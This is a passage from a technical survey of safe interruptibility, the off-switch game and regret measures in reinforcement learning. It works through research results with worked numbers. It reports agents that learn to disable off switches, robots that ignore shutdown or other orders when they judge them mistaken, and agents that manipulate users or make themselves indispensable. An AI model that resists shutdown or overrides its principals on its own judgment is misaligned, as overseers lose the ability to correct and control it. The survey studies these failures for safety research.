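The behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs. The averages follow from the rewards above, without discounting. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more, found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and cheat afterwards. Compared with that policy, the Q-learner has a regret of 5.3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have the highest regret in the environment as it is, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most preferable here, because an agent that keeps getting caught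 makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

### All computable environments

Small tables of states are much simpler than the real world, so Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent that can learn almost anything could be safely interruptible. They first considered AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over all computable environments at once. AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal without extra exploration, so they turned to an agent that Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011 for deterministic computable environments.

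This agent has a numbered list of every such environment. It finds the first one that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for it. Occasionally it acts at random, in bursts that grow longer over time. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent so that θ could rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With the original frequency, θ would have had to rise more slowly, as 1 − 1/log(log t), and after a million steps the agent would still ignore about 38% of presses, compared with 7%.

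They prove that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. Evidence rules out an environment permanently, so the agent only moves forward through its list. It can't move past the true environment, so it eventually stops. Suppose it stops at a wrong environment whose best policy keeps doing badly in the true one. Then some sequence of actions of limited length would expose the error. The agent will eventually perform such a sequence during an uninterrupted burst of random actions, so it could not have stopped there.

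"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose only one particular sequence of ten actions would expose an error, the agent has four actions to choose from, and the operator presses the button at every step. After a million steps, the chance that a random burst starts with the right ten actions, all uninterrupted, is about 4 in a billion billion. The agent is also uncomputable, so the theorem is best read as an answer to the theoretical worry that any sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must learn to resist interruption, not as a design.

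Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give policy search as an example. This is a sizeable gap, because policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, are now the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong also set aside scheduled interruptions. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night ought to put down whatever it is carrying at 1:59, but an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

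### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, interruptions can distort what they learn even if each agent is perfectly interruptible by itself. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob never interrupts his own car, but it learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty, because Adam's braking slows both cars. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake even though his controls still work.

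The 2016 definition doesn't carry over, because it relies on convergence to an optimal policy. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms come with no guarantee that the group will settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic* safe interruptibility by how the agents learn at each step. It has two conditions:

1. Some sequence θₜ rising to 1 still lets the agents visit every state and try every action infinitely often.
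2. Given the agents' current Q-tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next Q-table does not depend on θ.

The second condition holds for Q-learners that record every agent's actions together. Such a learner can attribute a bad outcome to the combination of actions that produced it, and an interruption changes only how often each combination occurs. But the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of agents, so developers often use independent learners, which record only their own actions.

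Independent learners fail the condition even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent has come to choose 0 on 90% of rounds, so choosing 0 earns the first agent 1 on 90% of rounds. If interruptions then force the second agent to choose 1 on 90% of rounds, choosing 0 earns the first agent 1 on only 9% of rounds. The first agent can't tell from its records why this happened, so the game itself seems to have changed.

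El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by giving every agent a signal at the end of each step that shows whether anyone was interrupted. The agents discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. Discarding steps is safe here, unlike in the rain example, because an interruption in this model affects only the choice of action. Given the state and the joint action, what happens next doesn't depend on whether anyone was interrupted, so the remaining steps still reflect the true odds of each outcome.

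This leaves the agents with less data to learn from. With 20 agents, each interrupted independently on a fifth of its steps, only about 1% of steps are free of interruptions. The guarantee is also weaker than the single-agent one. It protects each step of learning but doesn't ensure a good outcome, and in a game with several stable outcomes, interruptions can still influence which one the agents reach.

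### The 2017 gridworld results

The warehouse with the button was an early test of these predictions on neural networks. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, which learns on-policy, and Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. As before, the direct walk scores higher than the detour under the hidden R*.

A2C learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow did not. Rainbow's result makes the off-switch environment an exception to the generally poor scores under the hidden functions. The difference was small, about 4 points in an environment where the goal is worth 50.

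Rainbow's good result depended on two choices by the experimenters. They turned off a standard feature that computes targets over several steps, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. They also changed the code so that, when an interruption overrode the network's proposed action (left, towards the goal), Rainbow recorded the action the robot took instead (up, into a wall). If Rainbow had recorded the proposed action, moving left from the interruption cell would have appeared to leave the robot stuck half the time, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile.

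The same indifference is harmful in another of the suite's environments, where the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on the way to a coin worth 50, but then acts at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the route as if it could still choose all its actions. A version of Rainbow with the Sarsa update avoided it. Langlois and Everitt later found the same pattern on the off-switch grid and a smaller version of the whisky grid. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

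### When the interruption shows up in the state

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that an interruption changes the agent's actions and nothing else that the agent can observe. Suppose the robot on the tile had a status light that showed "shut down", and its description of the state included this light. Entering the tile would then lead half the time to a state worth nothing. With only this change to the state description, Q-learning would value the direct route at 0.295 instead of 0.590. Since the detour is worth 0.430, the robot would learn to disable the tile.

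Hiding the button from the agent isn't enough to prevent this. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, point out that a robot might lock a door during random exploration and find that its trials last longer and bring more reward. It would learn to lock the door without ever detecting a button behind it.

They also trained a Q-learner that did learn to disable its button. In their grid, a simulated human occasionally presses a button that steers the agent away from the cell where it earns reward. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 per trial. An agent that was interrupted only after training accepted the interruptions and earned 5,655. An agent that was interrupted during training learned to walk to the button and disable it, and earned 9,945. If we treat 5,655 as the best a compliant agent could do, the interruption loss is 4,312, evasion loses 22, and the compliance regret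 is 4,290. This doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, probably because the agent processed the remote control as something that happened to it rather than as a series of its own actions.

The objection also applies to the robot in the rain, because when a human carries it indoors, the robot moves without taking any action. The theorem covers this case only if the robot could have gone in by itself and its records list the move as its own action.

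One reply is that designers control how interventions are recorded. Langlois and Everitt note that an experimenter can sometimes choose whether an intervention counts as a modified action, which Q-learning ignores, or as part of how the environment works, which it takes into account. An agent could then ignore its off switch when learning and still learn to avoid the whisky. But someone has to sort the interventions in advance and keep every trace of those counted as modified actions out of what the agent observes.

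That is harder for an agent that is itself part of the world it acts on. The usual assumption, which Leike and colleagues call "dualistic", is that agent and environment are strictly separate and exchange only actions and observations. In reality the agent is a program on a computer that is part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this creates, describes such an agent as a physical system made of parts that can be modified. The trigger I and the sequence θ belong to the agent in the 2016 scheme, so in a real machine they would be among the parts that can be modified.

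Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the agent completely. When someone presses their modified button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation, where it continues its task and keeps collecting reward while the human moves the real robot out of danger. A copy of the agent that cannot learn then steers the robot back to its work before the original regains control. In the grid, the agent earned the full 9,967 despite spending 263 steps away from its post, and it never learned to disable the button. The method requires a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality, which is easy to make for a grid but much harder for a building. It also requires that the agent can neither observe nor alter the switching circuits, and Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee for an agent that can do either.

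## When does deferring to a human cost value, and when does it add value?

Orseau and Armstrong assumed the reward function was correct, so an interruption could only interfere with learning. If the reward function might be wrong, an interruption is also evidence about what the principal wants. Whether the agent should defer then depends on value under the true reward R*, and on whether the human or the agent knows more about that value.

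Measuring the principal's regret requires a comparison set of policies, and the simplest such set here contains only d, a policy that always defers to the human.

Regret(π; {d}, R*) = V(d, R*) − V(π, R*)

A positive number means the principal would have done better if the agent had deferred, and a negative number means the principal gained because the agent did not defer.

### Acting, switching off or waiting

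In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it tries to get as much value for the human as it can. It has three options:

- **Act** without asking, which yields U.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Wait**, which means announcing the plan and letting the human choose. The human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

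If p(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, the incentive to wait rather than take the better alternative is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a warehouse robot wants to move a crate. It estimates a 70% chance that the move is worth 4 and a 30% chance that the move breaks something and is worth −6. Acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the human blocks every bad move. The incentive to wait is therefore 1.8, the average loss the human prevents.

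Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, the principal's regret for acting without asking is also 1.8.

The result depends on the human's choice tracking U. If the human tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 0.5, half as much as acting, and the off switch would give the robot no information about U. In an ordinary MDP, an agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward function and use the average. It can't do that here, because the human's decision carries information about which reward function is correct.

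### Human error and robot certainty

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the move is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e, so Δ = 1.8 − 4.6e. The table gives Δ for three levels of confidence in the move.

| Robot's confidence that the move is good | Δ, no errors | Δ, 5% errors | Δ, 10% errors | Δ, 25% errors | Error rate at which Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
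| 70% | 1.80 | 1.57 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.73 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.95 | 1.5% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right will act without deferring if the human gets even one decision in fifty wrong. If that confidence is justified, the human benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

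Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 the human is always right, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

Δ = σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

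Here p′ is the slope of p, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the gain from the human being more likely to allow better actions. The second term is the expected loss if the human's decisions were random. If the human makes no mistakes and μ = 1, Δ is about 0.396 at σ = 2, 0.083 at σ = 1 and 0.004 at σ = 0.5.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from the preferences the human communicates. Uncertainty about those utilities is again necessary for the robot to leave its off-switch enabled, because a robot without it will disable the switch if the human is only boundedly rational. The table shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient.

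A designer can make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but the extra deference can lose value. Suppose 99% of moves are good and the human errs 10% of the time, but the designer programs the robot to believe that only 70% are good. The robot calculates an incentive to defer of 1.34 and waits, which loses the principal 0.34 per decision. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from excess uncertainty was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes the problem by saying that a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

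Δ and the principal's regret can have opposite signs because the robot calculates Δ from its own beliefs, while the principal's regret depends on how often the robot's moves are actually good. A large Δ is evidence that the robot will not disable its off switch, but the principal may still be losing value from the waiting.

The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

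### What a robot gains by disobeying

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but in practice a robot would have to learn what people want from what they tell it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round and may follow it or not. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or noise. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from past orders using inverse reinforcement learning.

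They measure the result with the autonomy advantage:

Autonomy advantage = E[R*(robot's action) − R*(human's order)]

The robot's advantage is the principal's regret relative to a policy of pure obedience, with the sign reversed. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the reward weights, earns at least as much expected reward on every round as a robot that always obeys. As it learns the weights, its advantage over the obedient robot approaches a ceiling, the reward lost to the human's mistakes. By then it follows orders only when they are optimal, so it ends up always obeying only if the human always gives the best order.

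In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features, and both the feature values and their weights were random. The simulated human had β = 2, so it picked the better of two options about 73% of the time when their values differed by 2. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the set under which the orders it had seen were most probable. Its advantage rose to its maximum while its obedience fell. When the human was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain more, but it took longer to do so because the orders gave less information about the weights.

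Negative regret for the principal is desirable in this setting, because the robot is correcting mistakes that its owner would want corrected. But each round is independent of the one before, so orders here have no lasting consequences, unlike a shutdown order. A robot that wrongly ignores a shutdown order may not get another chance to learn from the mistake.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The guarantee also requires a correct model of what the human cares about. Suppose a warehouse worker cares about speed and about how fragile a box is, but the robot's model includes only speed. When the worker orders the slow route for a box of glasses, the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the fast one.

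Milli and colleagues simulated errors of this kind by removing features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning that its owner would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. They call this "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot was more obedient than with the true model and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. A wrong assumption about β made no difference to the maximum likelihood robot, because it rescales all the estimated weights by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

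They also propose a check for missing features. For almost any single order, some set of weights can explain it, so a maximum likelihood robot with an adequate model should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and counts how many of those orders it would have agreed with. If the share is well below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

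Ryan Carey's counterexamples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* involve errors that a robot cannot notice. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, models a human and a robot that share a reward function only the human knows.

In the first example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky route is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the human knows the value of θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky route at 2 + 52θ instead.

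A faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human orders. It calculates that this route is worth either 2 or 54, so it treats any order to take the safe route as a mistake. It infers nothing about θ from the order and expects to gain 27 on average by ignoring it. When θ is 1, the principal loses 51. This happens in 5% of cases and reduces the value of the whole arrangement to −1.05 at best, compared with 1.5 if the robot never had the fault. The principal's regret against a faultless robot is therefore 2.55.

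Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route. The button makes no difference, because the faulty robot ignores the shutdown order for the same reason. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can always order the safe route and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

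Hard-coding works only if the robot has to pass the button. In another version, the faulty robot can take a detour around the button and does so, and the loss is again 50. Rewarding the robot for shutting down helps if the detour slightly lowers its reward, but not if the detour slightly raises it. Holtman found the same sensitivity in the car factory.

According to Carey, the earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's reward from what it observes, and a robot with a sign error doesn't. The trial period doesn't catch every such error either. Suppose the robot's software records a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always carries out the worse one. While the human gives the orders, the robot predicts them perfectly. After the trial, it picks the worse action on every round. If the better action is shutting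 down, the robot never shuts down again.

The sign error shows that a robot's own estimate of regret is a poor safeguard. The faulty robot calculates its regret relative to obedience as −27, but when θ is 1 the true figure is 51. Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the program is wrong, combined with a robot that has no incentive to remove the module.

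### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The incentive to wait can also disappear without a programming error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human decides correctly, and that asking carries no penalty.

Suppose a robot plays a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human orders a shutdown. In a one-round game the robot would comply, since it could get nothing better than 0. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the other action in the next round. If the human approves, the robot collects 99 instead of 0.

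The robot has disobeyed a direct order to shut down, yet the principal's regret relative to compliance is −99. According to the post, the problem arises because the human can only say "go ahead" or "shut down". If the human can also say "wait", they can reject one proposal without ending the game. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that nothing else is worth trying either, so it has no reason to refuse.

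That repair relies on the human answering correctly, which gets harder as plans get longer. A person might judge single steps reliably but wrongly reject one in ten good hundred-step plans. The post suggests having the human approve only small steps, but this requires many more questions. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be corrigible but close to useless. If each question reduces value by c, the incentive to wait falls from Δ to Δ − c. In the crate example, a robot that is 95% sure and has a faultless supervisor should stop asking once c exceeds 0.3.

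Based on these cases, the post suggests that corrigibility is a continuum. When its robots disobey a shutdown order, they mostly pause or wait for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan that prompted the order. This behaviour may prevent an immediate catastrophe even though it breaks the strict definition of corrigibility. The post leaves open whether anyone can bound the harm such an agent does.

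One commenter on the post doubts that these agents are close to corrigible in the relevant sense. The commenter argues that human error does little damage if the robot knows exactly how the human errs, and that the danger comes from a wrong model of human error or human values. A robot with such a model may not fail gracefully, as the sign error shows. The commenter also questions whether small steps are safe to approve, since nobody could judge a computer's plan by inspecting the individual bits it sends over the internet.

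### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In all these games the human knows at least as much about the value of an action as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each side its own information. The human still decides rationally, and both sides want the same outcome.

In the main example, an assistant has code that would delete files on the human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

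| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. A human with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1 by agreeing, so they refuse. A human with version 2.0 would get an average of 2, so they agree. Always waiting therefore has an expected payoff of 1.

The best arrangement is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait for the human's answer only when the code is modern. A human who is asked then knows that the code is modern, and agrees only if the version is 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The principal's regret for this assistant, measured against one that always waits, is −0.75, even though the human never makes a mistake.

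Deferring loses the principal 0.75 here only because the assistant can't tell the human which kind of code it has. If it could, the human could make every decision with full knowledge, and always waiting would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without losing value.

Giving the human more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example with three operating systems, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, and the arrangement is worth 1. When the human sees the full number, the best arrangement is worth 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send more messages can also reduce deference if it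 still can't tell the human everything.

In each of these cases, the extra information raises or leaves unchanged the best value the human and the assistant can achieve together. This holds only if the human draws the right conclusion from being asked. If the human ignores what being asked implies, extra information can make the outcome worse, and an assistant might have an incentive to keep the human less informed.

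The principal's regret in this game is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant defers. Garber and colleagues also caution that a single payoff number may leave out some of what people care about, perhaps including staying in control, so a policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one people would want. They leave open how often examples like these arise outside constructed games.

### When is the human no worse off than after a shutdown?

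A principal may not need the agent to find the best policy, as long as leaving it on is no worse than switching it off. In the regret formula, this means replacing d with a policy of immediate shutdown and requiring regret to be zero or less. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives conditions that guarantee this.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and can respond to such a request by opening a new chat window. They set the human's utility so that zero is an acceptable outcome, and call a policy beneficial if its expected utility is at least zero. A policy is certain to be beneficial if it is shutdown instructable, meaning it meets the same three conditions as their constrained optimisation: obedience, vigilance and caution (an expected utility under shutdown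 of at least zero). Obedience covers even requests that the human never makes. A vigilant human need only respond to the information they have, but the agent must not undermine this vigilance.

The proof has two cases. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy is therefore worth at least as much as a shutdown, which is worth at least zero by the third condition. Without that condition, an agent could meet the first two by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network that would fail if anybody switched the agent off.

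The guarantee allows a lot of regret compared with better policies. A vigilant human may ask for too many shutdowns. Suppose a supervisor blocks every bad crate move but also blocks 30% of the good ones, and 99% of moves are good. Waiting is worth 2.77, compared with zero for a shutdown and 3.90 for acting alone. The principal's regret for waiting is therefore −2.77 relative to a shutdown and 1.13 relative to acting alone. An agent can also manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good to make up for it, as in Carey and Everitt's example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

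An agent can also have low regret just because it judges well. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anybody asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but has worked out the user's real preferences and stops when it should. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy is worth −1 and shutdown is worth 0, so the regret against shutdown rises to 1.

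Carey and Everitt use changes like this to test whether the human is in control. A policy is non-obstructive if it remains at least as good as shutdown when the human's values and behaviour change. They prove that a policy meets the first two conditions exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human's vigilance intact. Like worst-case regret, the test covers a range of reward functions. The principal's regret under a single R* can't replace the test, because disobedience that never arises under that R* adds nothing to the average.

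These conditions are difficult to check in practice because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. But vigilance has to hold with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

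## What should the loss be divided by?

The robot in Leike and colleagues' warehouse has a compliance regret of 65.5 with the made-up distances from earlier, and the robot with the tile and the detour has one of 0.135. The first figure is nearly 500 times the second, but that doesn't show the first robot has a stronger reason to resist. Regret scales with the rewards, so multiplying every reward in the tile example by 1,000 would raise its compliance regret to 135, more than the warehouse figure. Raw regret can't be compared across tasks unless their rewards are in a common unit, such as money.

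The usual remedy is to divide the loss by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can reach:

Normalised regret = [V(best) − V(achieved)] / [V(best) − V(worst)]

Dividing a policy's loss by the worst policy's loss gives 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst one. According to the review of reference values in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) uses this score. The proportional regret in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* has the same denominator.

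To normalise compliance regret, we can treat the best compliant policy as the policy achieved and divide its regret by the difference between the best and worst returns. In the tile example the worst return is 0, because a robot that never reaches the goal earns nothing, so the score is 0.135/0.430 = 0.31. In the warehouse the worst return is −100 and the best is 37, so the score is 65.5/137 = 0.48. On this scale, the two incentives are of similar size.

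In *STARC*, a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue for dividing by the range, because a loss matters in relation to the total reward that an agent could have gained or lost. If the best and worst policies differ by barely more than the regret, the loss is large, however big the individual rewards are. An earlier bound by Gleave and colleagues instead compares regret with the size of the reward function, calculated from the squares of its rewards. Suppose the robot also earned 100 on its first step, whatever it did. A regret of 0.135 would look negligible next to a reward function of that size, but the range would still be 0.430 because every policy would earn the same 100.

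A common scale also lets researchers pool results from different environments. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) rescaled a true reward function and an imperfect proxy so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1 under each. They then optimised the proxy with increasing pressure and measured how far the true score fell from its peak. The true score fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which covered grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. They needed the rescaling to compare the sizes of these drops, though not to count them.

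### The best achievable value or the uninterrupted one?

A compliance regret of 0.135 is 31% of 0.430, the most any policy can earn with the tile in place, but only 23% of 0.590, the most a robot could earn without the tile. Both percentages are correct, so an author could make the incentive look smaller by choosing the second.

The first is the better measure of the incentive, because no policy in this environment can reach 0.590. Even if compliance meant earning nothing, compliance regret would be 0.430, so dividing by 0.590 would score a total loss as 73%, which is easy to misread.

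The larger denominator has the advantage that losses divided by it can be subtracted from one another. The interruption loss of the direct route is 50% of 0.590, the loss from evasion is 27%, and compliance regret is the difference, 23%. If we instead divide the interruption loss by 0.590 and compliance regret by 0.430, we get 50% and 31%, and the subtraction no longer works. A comparison of several kinds of loss should therefore use one denominator for all of them, even if it isn't the natural one for each.

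### Worst, random and inactive policies

The choice of lower reference value can matter even more. Suppose the warehouse also has a staircase, and driving down it gives the robot a value of −10. A competent robot would avoid the stairs, and the choice between the direct route and the detour is unchanged. But the range is now 10.43, so the normalised compliance regret falls from 31% to 1.3%.

Marklund and colleagues object to the worst case for a related reason. A capable and malicious agent would achieve that value, whereas the main worry in AI alignment is an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. They compare this to people who cut down a rainforest without intending to harm its animals. The animals would be far worse off if people set out to torture them. Some researchers use an even lower value, the lowest score that a task's interface permits, even if no policy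 can achieve it.

Mnih and colleagues (2015) used a different scale, on which 0 is the performance of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the performance of a human. Random actions are harmless in some environments and disastrous in others. An agent that pressed random keys in the building game Minecraft would hardly change anything, but an agent acting at random in a chemical plant might open the wrong valve. Suppose the best policy is worth 1 and an agent achieves 0.5. The agent's regret is 83% of the gap between best and random if random actions are worth 0.4, but only 5% if they are worth −9.

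Another reference value is inaction, where the agent is present but does nothing. Researchers who study side effects look for ways to stop agents from making unnecessary changes. They use inaction mainly to measure how much an agent has changed its environment, and they use that measurement to constrain the agent's behaviour, not to score its performance.

An inactive agent isn't always equivalent to having no agent. If people rely on a robot to deliver a parcel and it stands still, the parcel doesn't arrive, but somebody might have carried it by hand if they had never deployed the robot. Marklund and colleagues call the value with no agent deployed the **baseline value** and treat it as the threshold between a beneficial agent and a harmful one. Regret against the best policy can't show which side of that threshold an agent is on.

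Suppose the tile is faulty, so that R equals R*, and a worker would deliver the parcel in ten steps if there were no robot. The baseline value is then 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. A robot on the direct route is worth 0.295, which is worse than having no robot, while a robot on the detour is worth 0.430, which is better. If nobody would deliver the parcel without a robot, the baseline is 0 and either route is an improvement. The normalised regret of the direct route is 0.31 with either baseline.

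| Denominator for a loss of 0.135 | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst, with the staircase | 10.43 | 1.3% |
| Uninterrupted optimum | 0.590 | 23% |
| Best minus worst | 0.430 | 31% |
| Best minus no agent, with the worker | 0.082 | 165% |

The last score means that compliance loses more value than the best robot adds.

A 2021 blog post by Vanessa Kosoy proposes another reference value, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. It applies where the agent can hand over its decision at every step. The previous section's regret against a policy of pure deference uses the same reference point. This value depends on the human's skill. In the crate example, always deferring is worth 2.8 if the supervisor never errs and 1.65 if the supervisor errs a quarter of the time. An agent worth 2 is below the first figure and above the second, so a worse supervisor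 makes the same agent look better.

### Catastrophic performance

A single reference value can separate good outcomes from bad ones but can't grade them. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, and so does one that burns down the building. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference value well below the baseline, which they call the **orthogonal value**. Both use the principal's reward function R*:

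- Baseline value V∅ is the expected return from the present state if nobody deploys the agent.
- Orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a random sequence of states that is independent of R* and has the simplest possible distribution. "Simplest" means that the shortest computer program can calculate its probabilities.

They illustrate the second definition with Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city to the designer's taste, in a world of a billion blocks of 440 types. One simple distribution gives every possible world equal probability. A world drawn this way is rubble, with no parks or houses. It is also very unlikely to contain a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders, which is what this designer most detests. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case. It is roughly the value of a world without the benefits of past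 and continuing human effort.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

This is the same as V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥), so η is the share of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent has caused. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Rewards are high near a good cell and low near a bad cell, both placed at random. Past human activity has left the state fairly close to the good cell. If nobody deploys an agent, people move the state one step closer 80% of the time until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because the good and bad cells are equally likely to be anywhere and every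 cell has an average reward of zero. An agent that reduces the value to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

V is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which agent the design process will produce. A design that gives a value of 8 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise has an average of 7.2. That is only about 8% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, although people lose everything they had built up in one deployment in ten. The scale also stops at 1, so it doesn't distinguish a value of 0 from a value of −5.

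The orthogonal value is hard to calculate outside examples like the grid, where every sequence independent of R* has the same value. For Minecraft, Marklund and colleagues argue informally that any program describing a city worth having must be longer than the one for random worlds. They acknowledge that this depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state, but they consider such languages pathological.

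The definition depends only on outcomes, so a robot that disables every off switch it finds does not count as catastrophic as long as the expected value stays above the baseline.

### Changes that leave the score alone

Normalised regret stays the same if every policy's value rises by the same amount, because the increase cancels in both differences. It also stays the same if every value is multiplied by the same positive number, because the multiplier cancels in the division. If the loss is divided by the best value alone, the multiplier still cancels, but adding the same amount to every value changes the result. If every policy in the tile example earned an extra 0.9, compliance regret would still be 31% of the range, but it would fall from 31% to 10% of the best value.

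A less obvious way to shift every value equally is potential-based shaping. A designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

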